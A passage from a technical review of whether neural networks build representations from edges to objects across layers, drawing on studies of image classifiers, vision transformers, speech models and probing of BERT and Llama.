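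The large drop after the 6×6 shuffle does not show that ResNet-50 assembles parts either. Each tile is about 37 pixels wide, so a 33-pixel window fits within a single tile in only 5 of 37 positions in each direction. The shuffle therefore leaves only about 2 per cent of such windows intact, compared with about a third for the 3×3 grid. A BagNet with 33-pixel windows, which by design ignores their arrangement, would probably also do badly on the 6×6 shuffle and much better on the 3×3 one.

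A small loss of accuracy on the 3×3 shuffle does not show that a network ignores whole objects, even though the shuffle looks like a more direct test of them. ResNet-50 lost only 17 per cent of its accuracy, but people, who can certainly perceive whole shapes, lost less than 4 per cent. A tile 75 pixels wide can contain an animal's entire head, which is often enough to identify it.

There is also a problem with comparing the columns of the table, because a shuffle may simply destroy more information than a smoothing filter does. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put both kinds of damage on one scale. They described each image by a fixed set of handcrafted measurements and calculated J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage from a transformation is then

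SDI = 1 − J(damaged) / J(clean).

If J falls from 2 to 1.5, for example, the damage is 0.25. The researchers suppressed texture with Gaussian blur and disrupted shape with a warp that displaces points across the image. At comparable levels of damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from the blur than from the warp. The researchers interpret this as stronger reliance on texture.

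That reopens the question but does not restore the original claim, because blur also softens the edges of small parts. In a representative setting, it reduced one of Jiang and colleagues' measures of edge structure to 57 per cent of its original value. A network that relied on beaks and eyes could therefore be impaired more by blur than by a warp that moved them. Jiang and colleagues accept that their method does not perfectly isolate shape from texture, and that the result depends on the transformations and measurements they chose. The remaining dispute is largely about whether the local evidence consists of surfaces or small contours, and neither answer would show that a network assembles whole objects.

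### Shape that is readable but not used

A network could represent shape in its late layers and still classify by texture. Hermann and colleagues tested this by training linear probes on frozen layers of AlexNet and ResNet-50, using the cue-conflict images. One probe classified shape and another texture, with 16 options each, so chance accuracy was 6.25 per cent.

In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the probes identified the shape 77.9 per cent of the time and the texture 65.6 per cent. In the last block of ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2 per cent for shape and 80.9 per cent for texture. Yet when the networks classified conflict images, AlexNet gave the shape's category only 19.3 per cent of the time and ResNet-50 only 16.3 per cent. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on conflict images, which the networks had never seen. Even so, these layers clearly contained a good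 deal of shape information that had little influence on the networks' answers.

This weakens direct inferences from how a network classifies images to what it represents. A network that classifies a cat with elephant skin as an elephant may still represent the cat's shape. But a probe that identifies the shape category doesn't show that the network represents the whole cat, because an ear or a stretch of outline could be enough to identify it.

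Shape also became harder to read from the networks' features in the final stages, through AlexNet's fully connected layers and after ResNet-50 averaged its features over all positions. The mid-peak view attributes late decline to having to produce a token, so it predicts little or no decline in image classifiers. These results are evidence against that explanation, but weak evidence, because averaging over positions discards layout whatever the network has learned.

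Hermann and colleagues traced much of the texture preference to how researchers prepare training images. Researchers usually train networks on random crops, some as small as 8 per cent of the picture, which often cut off an object's outline. Training on central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent. With larger random crops, colour distortion, blur, noise and longer training, the shape bias reached 62.2 per cent, though accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6 to 71.1 per cent. Networks can also learn large shapes when the task requires it. Given large letters made of small copies of another letter, AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

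### Ten thousand features in one ResNet-50

The experiments above compare broad categories of cue. Fel and colleagues instead examined individual features, and asked how much of the network each one needs. They used the 10,000 features from the next-to-last layer of their ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. For each feature z, they measured how well a linear probe could read its value from each of n layers, and defined its complexity as

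K = 1 − (1/n) × Σ I_V(layer ℓ → z),

where I_V is usable information with linear probes as the permitted readers. In other words, K is 1 minus the feature's average readability over the layers.

In an invented network of four layers, where a readability of 1 is perfect, a detector for green might have a readability of 0.9 in every layer. Its average is then 0.9, so K is 0.1. A detector for whiskers might have readabilities of 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.9, which average 0.275, so K is 0.725. But K depends only on the average, not on the order of the readabilities. A feature with a readability of 0.275 in all four layers would have the same K as the whisker detector, although it would not have emerged late.

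To interpret the features, Fel and colleagues grouped them into 150 clusters and examined 30. The simplest features included colours, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermark text. Features of medium complexity included human elements, although ImageNet has no general class for people. The most complex included ears, curves, insect legs and whiskers. This order fits the hierarchy view reasonably well, and the complexity measure does not depend on anyone's judgement of what looks abstract.

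The bypass connections carry colours forward to the final layer, but information about the 100 most complex features built up gradually, both in the state passed from block to block and in what each block added to it. By about the third block, that state already contained nearly all the information about the 100 simplest features. One network can therefore preserve some early results almost unchanged while it builds others step by step, which combines elements of the refinement and hierarchy views.

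The features that mattered most to the output tended to be simple. The last step of the network is linear, so one can calculate exactly how much each feature adds to a class's score. After one pass through the training data, a feature's importance had no clear relation to its complexity. By the end of training, after 90 passes, the complex features generally contributed less. A network may build a detector for whiskers and still base most of its decision on features that were readable in much earlier layers.

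Training also changed where the important features became readable. The average complexity of all features rose quickly and then levelled off, but the average for the most important 1 per cent fell as training continued. Fel and colleagues compare this to sedimentation, with important features settling into earlier layers. But they extracted a new set of features after each pass, so the trend may be partly due to simple features replacing complex ones in the top 1 per cent, rather than the same features moving to earlier layers.

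K also assumes, as Fel and colleagues acknowledge, that every layer makes a feature as easy as possible for a linear probe to read. If a layer holds a feature in a form that only later layers can decode, K overestimates the feature's complexity. Fel and colleagues think this assumption clearly fails early in training, which is another reason to be careful with the sedimentation result.

The extraction method may also favour simple features. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to compute two properties of a list of zeros and ones. The easy one was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and each property determined one output, but the easy property accounted for far more of the variation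 in the next-to-last layer's activations. A method that finds features by reconstructing activations, as Fel and colleagues' does, might therefore capture simple features well but miss or split up complex ones that matter just as much.

### Rearranging the same parts

To test for assembly directly, researchers need images that contain the same parts in different arrangements. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make such pairs in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. For instance, the same sixteen square tiles form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network scores a point only if it classifies both pictures correctly. With nine categories, guessing would succeed on about 1.2 per cent of pairs.

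The three BagNets scored between 1.4 and 5.5 per cent, so local features and the joins between tiles are not enough to solve the task. ResNet-50 scored 16.7 per cent, so it evidently uses arrangement to some extent, but not enough to classify most of the pairs. Training on stylised images greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on this score. The 81 per cent shape bias reported by Geirhos and colleagues therefore does not show that their retrained network assembled objects.

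Doshi and colleagues also followed the representations through the layers. In ResNet-50, the representations of two pictures made from the same tiles were more alike than those of two pictures of the same kind of animal made from different tiles, even in the final layers. In EVA-CLIP, a vision transformer trained with both images and text, the same-animal pairs became more alike than the same-tile pairs in the second half of the network. The test can therefore detect a shift from parts to wholes, which makes the ResNet-50 result more informative. However, the pictures are generated paintings and ResNet-50 was trained on photographs, so some of its errors may come from the unfamiliar style.

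The weakest version of the hierarchy claim still holds for standard ImageNet-trained convolutional networks. Colours and lines become readable in earlier layers than ears and insect legs, and training produces that order. The strongest version looks even less plausible than before, since simple features often dominate the decision. It remains unclear whether the average feature becomes more abstract. There is also little evidence that the late layers of a conventionally trained ResNet-50 represent objects as arrangements of parts. Networks with modern training may do this more, since the 6×6 shuffle harmed them much less.

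No experiment has yet tested whether these networks use the arrangement of parts when they classify ordinary photographs. Researchers could show a network each tile of a photograph separately, with the rest of the image blank, and add up the activations that the tiles produce in a given layer. Subtracting this sum from the activations for the complete photograph would leave a remainder that must depend on how the tiles combine. They could then delete that remainder and measure the loss of accuracy. Nonlinear units produce some remainder for any set of tiles, so the experiment would need a control in which the researchers deleted a remainder of equal size computed from shuffled tiles. If the network assembles objects, deleting the real remainder from late layers should reduce accuracy much more than the control does, and deleting part detectors from earlier layers should make most of the remainder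 disappear. If the network adds up local evidence, deleting either the real remainder or the control remainder should reduce accuracy only slightly, and by about the same amount.

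## Does the order survive a change of architecture or training objective?

Most of the classic evidence for an order from edges to objects comes from convolutional networks that classify photographs. The order might therefore result from convolution or from having to output categories, with depth contributing little. Vision transformers use little or no convolution, and many newer networks don't output categories, so researchers can test the two explanations separately.

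### Vision transformers learn to start small

A vision transformer can combine information from the whole image in its first layer. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, tested how much trained models do this. They measured the average distance over which each attention head, a unit that copies information between patches, copied it. In models trained on about 300 million images, the lowest layers had both short-range and long-range heads, while every head in the highest layers was long-range. Larger models trained only on ImageNet did not develop the short-range heads and were much less accurate. Raghu and colleagues suggest that local information early on is important for good performance, so a transformer has to learn what convolution provides by design. The comparison is only suggestive, because too little data can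 harm a large model in other ways.

They also used CKA to compare layers. The layers of a ResNet fell into distinct stages, but the low and high layers of a transformer were much more alike. Skip connections explain much of this similarity. When the researchers trained a transformer without them in one middle block, the layers before that block had little in common with the layers after it. Features could still appear in order across similar layers, because adding a few new features to a large preserved state would hardly affect the CKA score.

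In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) investigated the features by generating images that strongly activated individual units. Early layers responded to edges and textures, and later ones to parts of objects and then whole objects, much as in convolutional networks. The researchers describe this as a progression from "abstract patterns" to "concrete objects", so they use "abstract" for the early layers, while the usual account uses it for the later ones.

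They were surprised by how local the units remained. One unit in layer 5 responded to gravel, and in a photograph of a lizard on a gravel road it was active on the gravel but not on the lizard. Only the last layer spread information evenly over the image. When the researchers kept the summary token out of the first 11 of 12 layers, the model still classified 78.6 per cent of images correctly, compared with 84.2 per cent normally. But a unit can depend on a much larger area of the image than the area where it is active. Raghu and colleagues measured the area that units depend on and found that it became much wider about midway through the network.

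### Labelling the features layer by layer

*From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková et al., 2025) compared four vision transformers with the same 12-layer architecture but different training. One was trained to classify images, CLIP to match images with captions, and MAE to fill in hidden parts of an image, while DINOv2 was trained on unlabelled images. For each unit, an algorithm searched 20,000 common English words for the one that best fitted the images that most activated the unit.

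Colours were the main category in the first layer of all four models and had almost disappeared by the last, where objects and living things were prominent. The number of different labels also roughly doubled, from fewer than 100 in the early layers, where many units could share a label (19 units in the classifier's first layer were labelled "green"). The training method made some difference, as a larger share of MAE's units had labels for textures and materials than in the other models.

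Like Network Dissection, the method is biased towards objects over edges. Dorszewski and colleagues also discarded labels that fitted worse than the average for their layer, which left only about 320 of the 768 units in each layer with a label. The colour result is harder to attribute to vocabulary, since the method used the same word list for every layer.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) relies on human judgement instead. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers and labelled 6,600 features by hand. They too found colours and lines in early layers and objects in later ones. One feature in the first layer detected L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fell within a single patch. Another, in layer 5, responded to the foreheads of many different animals.

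In blind ratings, features from the middle layers were the hardest to interpret. Some seemed to represent the space between two objects, or the vanishing point of a scene. The researchers consider such features more abstract, which would fit the view that abstraction peaks in the middle layers. A vanishing point does depend on much of the picture and takes some computation to find. But a feature can also be hard to interpret because the autoencoder has separated it poorly from other features, so low ratings alone are not evidence of abstraction.

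### What the last layers keep

These studies found the same features appearing first, but they provide less evidence about what happens to those features in later layers. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (Mahaut and Baroni, 2026) examined this in four large models. Two were classifiers: a vision transformer and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. The others were DINOv2 and image GPT, a transformer that predicts a picture one pixel at a time.

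They scored photographs for edge density, warmth of colour and roughness of texture. For each property, they made three groups of 100 images, with high, medium and low scores. They then measured the share of an image's ten nearest neighbours in a layer that belonged to at least one of the same groups. This share was more than 48 per cent in the early layers of all four models, compared with about 15 per cent expected by chance. It fell considerably in the late layers of the classifiers but stayed high in DINOv2 and image GPT.

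Mahaut and Baroni tested for meaning with photographs that several people had named. They measured how much the names for each image overlapped with the names for its nearest neighbours in each layer. The overlap increased with depth in both classifiers and in DINOv2. In image GPT, it was low in all layers and highest in the middle ones. For a photograph of a dog, the nearest neighbours in the other models' late layers were all dogs, often of the same breed, while those in image GPT's late layers had no clear similarity in meaning.

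DINOv2 therefore became more abstract in one respect without becoming less concrete in another. This may simply be because it has the longest vectors of the four models, which gives it more room to keep both kinds of information. The test of meaning used only 50 images and their neighbours, at three depths per model, so it can't locate a peak precisely.

In ConvNeXt, probe accuracy changed erratically from layer to layer. A probe for one class could reach 100 per cent early on, drop to 50 per cent for several layers and then recover. Some of this may be noise, because ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class and Mahaut and Baroni tested each probe on a tenth of the set, which left about five images of the probe's class. But accuracy varied less for the transformers on the same test, and a comparison of nearest neighbours over 10,000 images was also irregular for ConvNeXt.

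Mahaut and Baroni suggest that convolution may be responsible, because it limits each layer to combining nearby features. But in their appendix, a ConvNeXt trained with the method used for DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, changed much more smoothly, though still less smoothly than the transformers. Its training data also differed, so it isn't clear how much of the added smoothness came from the objective.

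### Perception Encoder's best layers

Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, report a decline in the late layers of a model whose output is not low-level. Perception Encoder, developed at Meta, was trained to match images and videos with their captions. The researchers froze the largest version, which has 50 layers, and tested how well each layer served for tasks the model had not been trained on.

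| Task | Best layer | Score at best layer | Score at layer 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking objects through a video | 32 | 56.8 | 42.8 |
| Labelling every pixel | 44 | 41.5 | 38.6 |
| Estimating distance (error, lower is better) | 39 | 0.249 | 0.309 |

They also connected each of three layers to a language model and trained it to describe images and answer questions about them. The average score was 76.9 with layer 41, 78.1 with layer 47 and 75.9 with layer 50.

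Bolya and colleagues reasonably conclude that the best general features are not at the output, though general features need not be abstract. Tracking requires matching small regions between frames, so it should suffer if late layers discard spatial detail, as the hierarchy view predicts. Up to layer 32 of the model, each image patch drew mainly on the patches around it. From layer 33, every patch also drew on a few background patches that had begun to collect information about the whole image.

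The language scores fit this reading too. Almost all of the drop between layers 47 and 50 came from questions about documents, charts and other text in images, which need fine detail. The score on these questions fell from 65.9 to 56.6. Scores for describing images, the task closest to the training objective, rose from 112.8 at layer 41 to 115.7 at layer 47 and 116.7 at layer 50, the last layer.

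Bolya and colleagues then changed the training objective. They removed the last three layers and trained the rest together with a language model that had to produce text about images. Afterwards, the last remaining layer was best for every category of language task, including locating an object from a description, which the new training data did not cover. In another version, they trained the last layer to match both the model's own layer 41 and object outlines from a separate model. Tracking was then best at layer 50, with a score of 61.5.

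This is strong evidence that the position of the best layer depends on the objective, because the researchers started from the same network each time. However, the retrained versions also received extra data, so the objective was not the only thing that changed.

### Speech models that return to sound

Speech offers a clearer case of abstraction rising and then falling, because sounds, words and meanings form a natural scale. wav2vec 2.0 is a speech model that learns by identifying the sound features that belong in hidden stretches of a recording. *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* (2021) reports that the model's early transformer layers represent acoustic detail, and later ones represent speech sounds, then the identity of words, then their meaning. After that the order reverses, and the last layers become more like the input again.

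*Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models* (Pasad, Shi and Livescu, 2022) extended the analysis to eleven models, using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of a layer's activations that correlate best with a given property. The return towards the input was most pronounced in models that had to recover local sound features. It was weaker in HuBERT and similar models, which predict a category derived from a middle layer of a trained network. In these models, information about speech sounds and words was concentrated in higher layers. In untrained models, the representations changed little from one transformer layer to the next, so depth alone does not produce the pattern.

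HuBERT also provides a nearly controlled comparison. Its developers trained a first version to predict categories derived from simple acoustic measurements, and a later one to predict those derived from a middle layer of an earlier version. Pasad and colleagues cite the developers' finding that information about speech sounds peaked at a lower layer in the first version. Both versions had the same form of training task, so the more abstract target probably moved the peak to a higher layer.

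Further training has a similar effect. After researchers trained wav2vec 2.0 to transcribe speech, its last few layers no longer became more similar to the input with depth, and they represented words better. The review *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (2022) notes that the last two layers changed most.

One model in the comparison, FaST-VGS, doesn't fit. It learned only to match spoken descriptions with images, yet its representations also returned towards the input. Pasad and colleagues could not explain this. One possible reason is that its developers built it from eight layers of an already trained wav2vec 2.0, and it may have kept some of that model's pattern.

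### Text without attention, molecules and tables

Skean and colleagues' tests of text embeddings included Mamba, a state-space model that processes text by updating a running summary instead of using attention. Its middle layers outperformed its last layer, as in the transformers, but its representations were compressed less in the middle layers than Pythia's, although both models are trained to predict the next token. The late decline in usefulness therefore requires neither attention nor strong compression in the middle layers.

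The evidence from chemistry is weaker than it looks. *Unlocking Chemical Insights* (Pinto, 2025) tested five networks that represent molecules on 22 tasks, such as predicting toxicity or absorption by the body. In 81 per cent of network-task pairs, some intermediate layer did better than the last. The average gain was 5.4 per cent.

However, the networks had 12, 15, 5, 5 and 4 layers, and Pinto compared the last layer with the best of all the others. If every layer were equally good and only luck separated them, an intermediate layer would still come first 11 times in 12 in the 12-layer network, 3 times in 4 in the 4-layer network, and 84 per cent of the time on average across the five networks. The result suggests that the last layer has no special advantage, but it doesn't show that abstraction peaks earlier. Pinto also found no depth that was best across networks and tasks.

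Choosing layers to suit the task also helps in other fields. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (Batra, Gumber and colleagues, 2026) reports that combinations of layers chosen this way outperformed standard methods on several kinds of data, with larger gains in deeper networks. If different tasks need different layers, a single "best layer" is a poor measure of where a network is most abstract.

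Networks for tables of data do output a category. Given rows with known labels, such as borrowers marked by whether they repaid a loan, they predict the label of a new row without further training. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) studied six of these networks. Rows with different labels generally moved further apart with depth, and the separation did not generally decline before the output.

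Most of the useful processing happened in the early layers, though. When the researchers trained a separate output step for each layer, predictions were already good after only a few layers. Skipping an early layer usually did the most damage, while skipping a middle or late one often made little difference. They also trained a small model that applied a single layer up to six times. It performed almost identically to a version with six different layers, while applying the layer only once gave clearly worse results. This favours the refinement view, because these networks need repeated processing but apparently not a different kind at each depth.

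### Does the output explain the late layers?

Low-level features come first in every image and speech model in this report that researchers have checked for such features, with or without convolution. The late layers vary much more across models. A natural hypothesis is that abstract content declines near the end if the model's output is low-level and keeps increasing if the output is a category.

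Image GPT, wav2vec 2.0, the image classifiers and the networks for tables fit this pattern. The language models do too, if a word piece counts as low-level. HuBERT falls in between, as expected, since its target is neither raw sound nor a word. Bolya and colleagues cite several more cases that fit, including networks that learned to colour photographs, predict the next piece of a video or generate images. In these networks, the middle layers were better for classification than the last ones.

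Other cases are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Skean and colleagues found that MAE's layers became steadily better for classification up to the last one, although MAE learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images. A good explanation is that a separate decoder does the reconstruction, and researchers normally discard it before studying the rest of the model, so the last layer they examine doesn't produce the pixels. But BEiT showed the same steady improvement, and it predicts a code for each hidden patch directly from its last layer. This result fits the hypothesis only if those codes are much more abstract than pixels.

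SimCLR poses the opposite kind of problem. In work cited by the speech review, its intermediate layers contained more information about object classes than its final ones. SimCLR learns to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same photograph, so its output should ignore low-level changes such as cropping. But it also has to tell one photograph of a dog from another, and the class "dog" doesn't help with that.

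This suggests a better hypothesis, that late layers keep what the output requires and lose much of the rest. It would explain why SimCLR loses class information, why classifiers lose colour and texture, and why Perception Encoder loses spatial detail. Mahaut and Baroni suggest that DINOv2 keeps both low-level and abstract information because its objective requires both. That is plausible, but if researchers infer what an objective requires from what the network has kept, no result could count against the hypothesis.

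Skean and colleagues instead attribute the decline in image models to autoregression, in which a model predicts each piece from the preceding ones. Image GPT works this way, and so does AIM, which predicts the next patch and was also best for classification in its middle layers. Both also have low-level outputs, so either explanation could account for their decline. wav2vec 2.0 is evidence against autoregression as the only cause, because it uses context from both sides of a gap and its representations still return towards the input. BEiT also uses context from both sides but shows no decline, as the autoregression explanation predicts.

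Researchers could separate them by training copies of one transformer on the same images, from the same starting weights, with no separate decoder. Half the copies would predict hidden patches from the rest of the image, and the other half would predict each patch from those before it. Within each half, the copies would have different targets, ranging from the patch's average colour, through codes from successive layers of a fixed network, to the category of the object the patch belongs to. They would then test every layer for categories that were not among the targets, and for invariance to changes in texture and lighting.

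If the target controls the late layers, the peak should move towards the output as the target becomes more abstract, in both halves of the experiment. If autoregression causes the late decline, the copies that predict the next patch should show it even when they predict categories, and those that predict hidden patches should not show it even when they predict colours. If the peak stays at the same relative depth throughout, that would suggest the cause is the architecture or depth itself, and repeating the hidden-patch half with ConvNeXt would help to distinguish them.

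## Do probes reveal the order in which a language model computes?

Before neural networks became standard, software for analysing text usually worked as a pipeline, a fixed series of steps. It labelled each word as a noun, a verb and so on, then worked out the sentence's grammar, and only then dealt with meaning. The best-known evidence for a hierarchy in language models is a 2019 finding that BERT appears to go through the same steps in order from its lower layers to its upper ones. But that evidence comes from probes, which detect where a property can be read, and BERT may compute these properties in a different order.

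### How to calculate an expected layer

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) probed BERT for eight properties. The table illustrates them with the sentence "Pierre Vinken, 61 years old, will join the board".

| Task | What the probe has to predict, for example |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech | "board" is a noun |
| Constituents | "the board" is a noun phrase |
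| Dependencies | "board" is the object of "join" |
| Entities | "Pierre Vinken" is a person |
| Semantic roles | Vinken is the one who joins |
| Coreference | "he" in a later sentence is Vinken |
| Proto-roles | Vinken joins deliberately |
| Relations | one thing mentioned in a sentence causes another |

They used two measures of depth. For the first, they gave a single probe a blend of all the layers,

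s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + … + s_L h_L,

where h₀ is the starting vector of a token, h₁ to h_L are its vectors after each layer, and the weights s are positive and add up to 1. The probe learned these weights along with the task. Averaging the layer numbers using these weights gives a "centre of gravity". A large weight means that a layer is useful in combination with the others, which needn't be where the property first becomes readable.

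For the second measure, they trained a series of probes. The first could use only layer 0, the next could use layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the top. The gain from a layer is the improvement in score when the probe gets access to it:

Δ(ℓ) = Score(ℓ) − Score(ℓ − 1).

The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by these gains:

E = Σ ℓ·Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ).

Suppose the scores for layers 0 to 3 are 80, 90, 94 and 95. The gains are then 10, 4 and 1, and the expected layer is (1×10 + 2×4 + 3×1) / 15 = 1.4. If the same gains came in the opposite order, the expected layer would be 2.6. The 80 points that the probe scores from the starting vectors don't affect the result.

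Parts of speech had the lowest expected layer, followed by grammatical structure, entities, semantic roles and coreference. But this order depends on which of the two measures is used. *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) later reported a correlation of 0.933 between the tasks' expected layers and their positions in the pipeline, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the centre of gravity, the correlation was only 0.319, which could easily be chance with eight tasks.

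The order is also an average across sentences. Tenney and colleagues tracked the probes' predictions for individual sentences, including one about a baseball player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs". By layer 2 or 3, the semantic-role probe had identified Toronto as the one being beaten. The entity probe first labelled Toronto as a place and switched to an organisation, the team, only between layers 3 and 7. In another sentence, "china today" could be read as the name of a broadcaster, and the part-of-speech and entity probes both changed their labels at around layers 3 to 5. Tenney and colleagues concluded that BERT can revise low-level decisions using higher-level information, which a strict pipeline could not do.

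### Longer spans have later expected layers

The tasks also differ in how much text they span. An entity's name is usually a few neighbouring words, while "he" may refer to someone mentioned much earlier. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, tested whether this affects the order. They used the 12-layer version of BERT and every task except parts of speech, and sorted the test examples by the distance between the first and last word involved. For coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations, the expected layer rose as they included examples with longer distances.

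The mix of distances in a test set can reverse the apparent order of two tasks. Suppose dependencies have an expected layer of 3 over short distances and 6 over long ones, while entities have 4 and 7. Dependencies come first at either distance. But if the test set contains only long dependencies and short entities, the expected layer is 6 for dependencies and 4 for entities, so entities appear to come first. Slobodkin and colleagues found this reversal with the same two tasks. Dependencies had the lower expected layer when the tasks were compared within any one range of distances, but the higher one when all the dependencies spanned at least nine words and all the entities spanned three to five.

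Choosing the distances separately for each task can produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks. This is weaker evidence against the pipeline than it is often taken to be, because seven tasks have 5,040 possible rankings. Most were therefore impossible whatever the distances, and some pairs of tasks must always have kept their order. Many of the 196 would also require test sets unlike ordinary text. A more realistic comparison gives both tasks in a pair the same mix of distances. Even then, the gap between two tasks changed by as much as 1.24 layers, and some pairs swapped places.

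The order in BERT is therefore partly an order from short spans to long ones. Unlike a convolutional network, BERT can connect any two words in its first layer, so it would have had to learn such an order. The order may also come from the probe. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tested probes for grammatical links at one layer of BERT and two newer models. A distance of three words lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the probes tended to link words simply because they were close together. A long link could therefore have a late expected layer because the probe needs a stronger signal to detect it, even if BERT connected the two words early.

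### Where grammar ends and meaning begins

A late expected layer can also mean that a property has no particular location. If every layer of the 24-layer BERT added the same gain, the expected layer would be 12.5, even though the middle layers contributed no more than the others. Niu and colleagues found nearly this pattern for the last three tasks in the pipeline, whose gains were too spread out to assign to any region. The largest gain came in the first four layers for all eight tasks, and in the first layer for six of them.

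Some of the gains were negative, even though each probe had access to everything the previous one had. Tenney and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, in which a probe learns accidental patterns in its training examples. They are probably right, but if adding a layer can lower a score by chance, small positive gains in the upper layers are also hard to trust.

Niu and colleagues also re-examined a 2019 study by Jawahar and colleagues, which had used ten tasks to place surface information at the bottom of BERT, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. The probes for surface properties, such as sentence length, did best at layers 3 and 4 of 12. The probes for syntax did best at layers 6 to 9, but so did four of the five probes for meaning. The best layer is also not very informative, since the tense probe's score differed by only 0.3 percentage points between layers 6 and 11.

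Niu and colleagues then built a probe that could weight layers and words differently for each sentence. The rank correlation between the layers it relied on and the supposed order was 0.503 for all ten tasks, but only 0.134 without the two surface tasks. They argue that the evidence is equally consistent with a pipeline and with BERT handling syntax and meaning in parallel throughout its layers.

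de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, are more favourable to the pipeline. They tested a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one on Dutch text and found roughly the same order of tasks as in English. But a single task turned out to be spread over many layers. They examined the 1,720 words whose part of speech at least one of their 26 single-layer probes got wrong. Closed classes of word, such as pronouns, became easier to identify up to about layer 6 and then mostly stayed that way. Verbs kept improving for longer than nouns, and adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in the later layers. The probes on the multilingual model correctly labelled the Dutch word "maar" ("but") as a conjunction at first, mislabelled it as an adverb from layer 3 to layer 7, and then got it right again.

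In both models, the layer-mixing weights peaked between layers 5 and 9 and fell towards the output. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the last layers discard generalisations to get back to word pieces, as the mid-peak view predicts.

### Has the probe found a property or learned a task?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it might do well by learning the task itself. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with control tasks, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random label, so that "board" might always be a 7 and "join" always a 3. These labels have no linguistic content, so a probe can only memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For example, a probe that gets 95 per cent of parts of speech right but also 90 per cent of the random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, so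 its 95 per cent is weak evidence that the layer represents grammar. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) report in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* that linear probes generally do well on this check.

The check matters most for parts of speech, because a probe can often predict them just by recognising the word. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) cites earlier work which found that information about individual words is concentrated in the lower layers. Parts of speech might therefore appear as the first step of the pipeline only because words are easiest to recognise in those layers. A control task at every layer would help to measure this effect, but it would not show whether the model uses the information the probe reads.

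### Phrases before clauses

*Derivational Probing* (2025) compares parts of a single sentence's structure rather than different tasks. In "The concert caused a major stir", the grammatical link between "major" and "stir" is inside a phrase, while the link between "caused" and "stir" connects the main verb to the rest of the sentence. The researchers trained a probe to transform BERT's vectors so that the distance between two words matched the number of links separating them in the sentence's grammatical tree. They reconstructed the tree from those distances and calculated an expected layer for each kind of link.

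In both sizes of BERT, links inside phrases had lower expected layers than links to the main verb. This is consistent with the hierarchy view, in which BERT builds phrases and then combines them into a clause. But the study did not match the two kinds of link for distance, and links to the main verb will often be longer, so the objection about span applies here too.

GPT-2 didn't show the same order, as both kinds of link had similar expected layers. One likely reason is that GPT-2 reads from left to right, so at the word "concert" it cannot yet build the whole structure, whereas BERT can. Most current language models also read from left to right, which makes BERT a poor guide to them. Yet *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 articles on syntax in transformers, found that BERT and its variants accounted for 58 per cent of the results.

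*Derivational Probing* also tested sentences in which a second noun comes between subject and verb, such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes". Each model scored the correct verb form higher in about 98 per cent of 1,000 cases. When the smaller BERT failed, it had tended to connect the main verb too early, and when the larger one failed, too late. The paper infers that there is a best time to connect the verb. This is little more than a suggestion to follow up, because there were only 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other, and the two models showed opposite patterns.

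### Items, pairs and analogies in Llama

In *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, Bogdan (2025) looked for a hierarchy in two Llama models by giving them very short texts and training linear probes on each layer. The texts ranged from the meaning of one word to a comparison between two pairs of words.

He started with the smaller model, which has 28 layers. He gave it texts that named a single item, such as "An apple", and used probes to predict 20 properties (e.g. being edible) that people had listed for 300 objects. The probes predicted these properties best at layers 2 to 7.

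For pairs, one probe predicted how likely people thought it was to find an object in a scene, such as a tractor on a farm. Another predicted whether two words were related, as "church" and "organ" are. A third predicted whether an animal would eat a food. Bogdan trained this third probe on plant-eaters and tested it on meat-eaters, or the reverse, so it could not succeed by memorising which foods went with "yes". The probes for pairs worked best at layers 8 to 12.

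To test analogies, Bogdan gave the model texts such as "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken". The harder version of the test made an analogy invalid by swapping only the last two words. Each half still contained a sensible pair, so the error could be detected only by comparing the halves. The analogies were most readable at layers 10 to 15.

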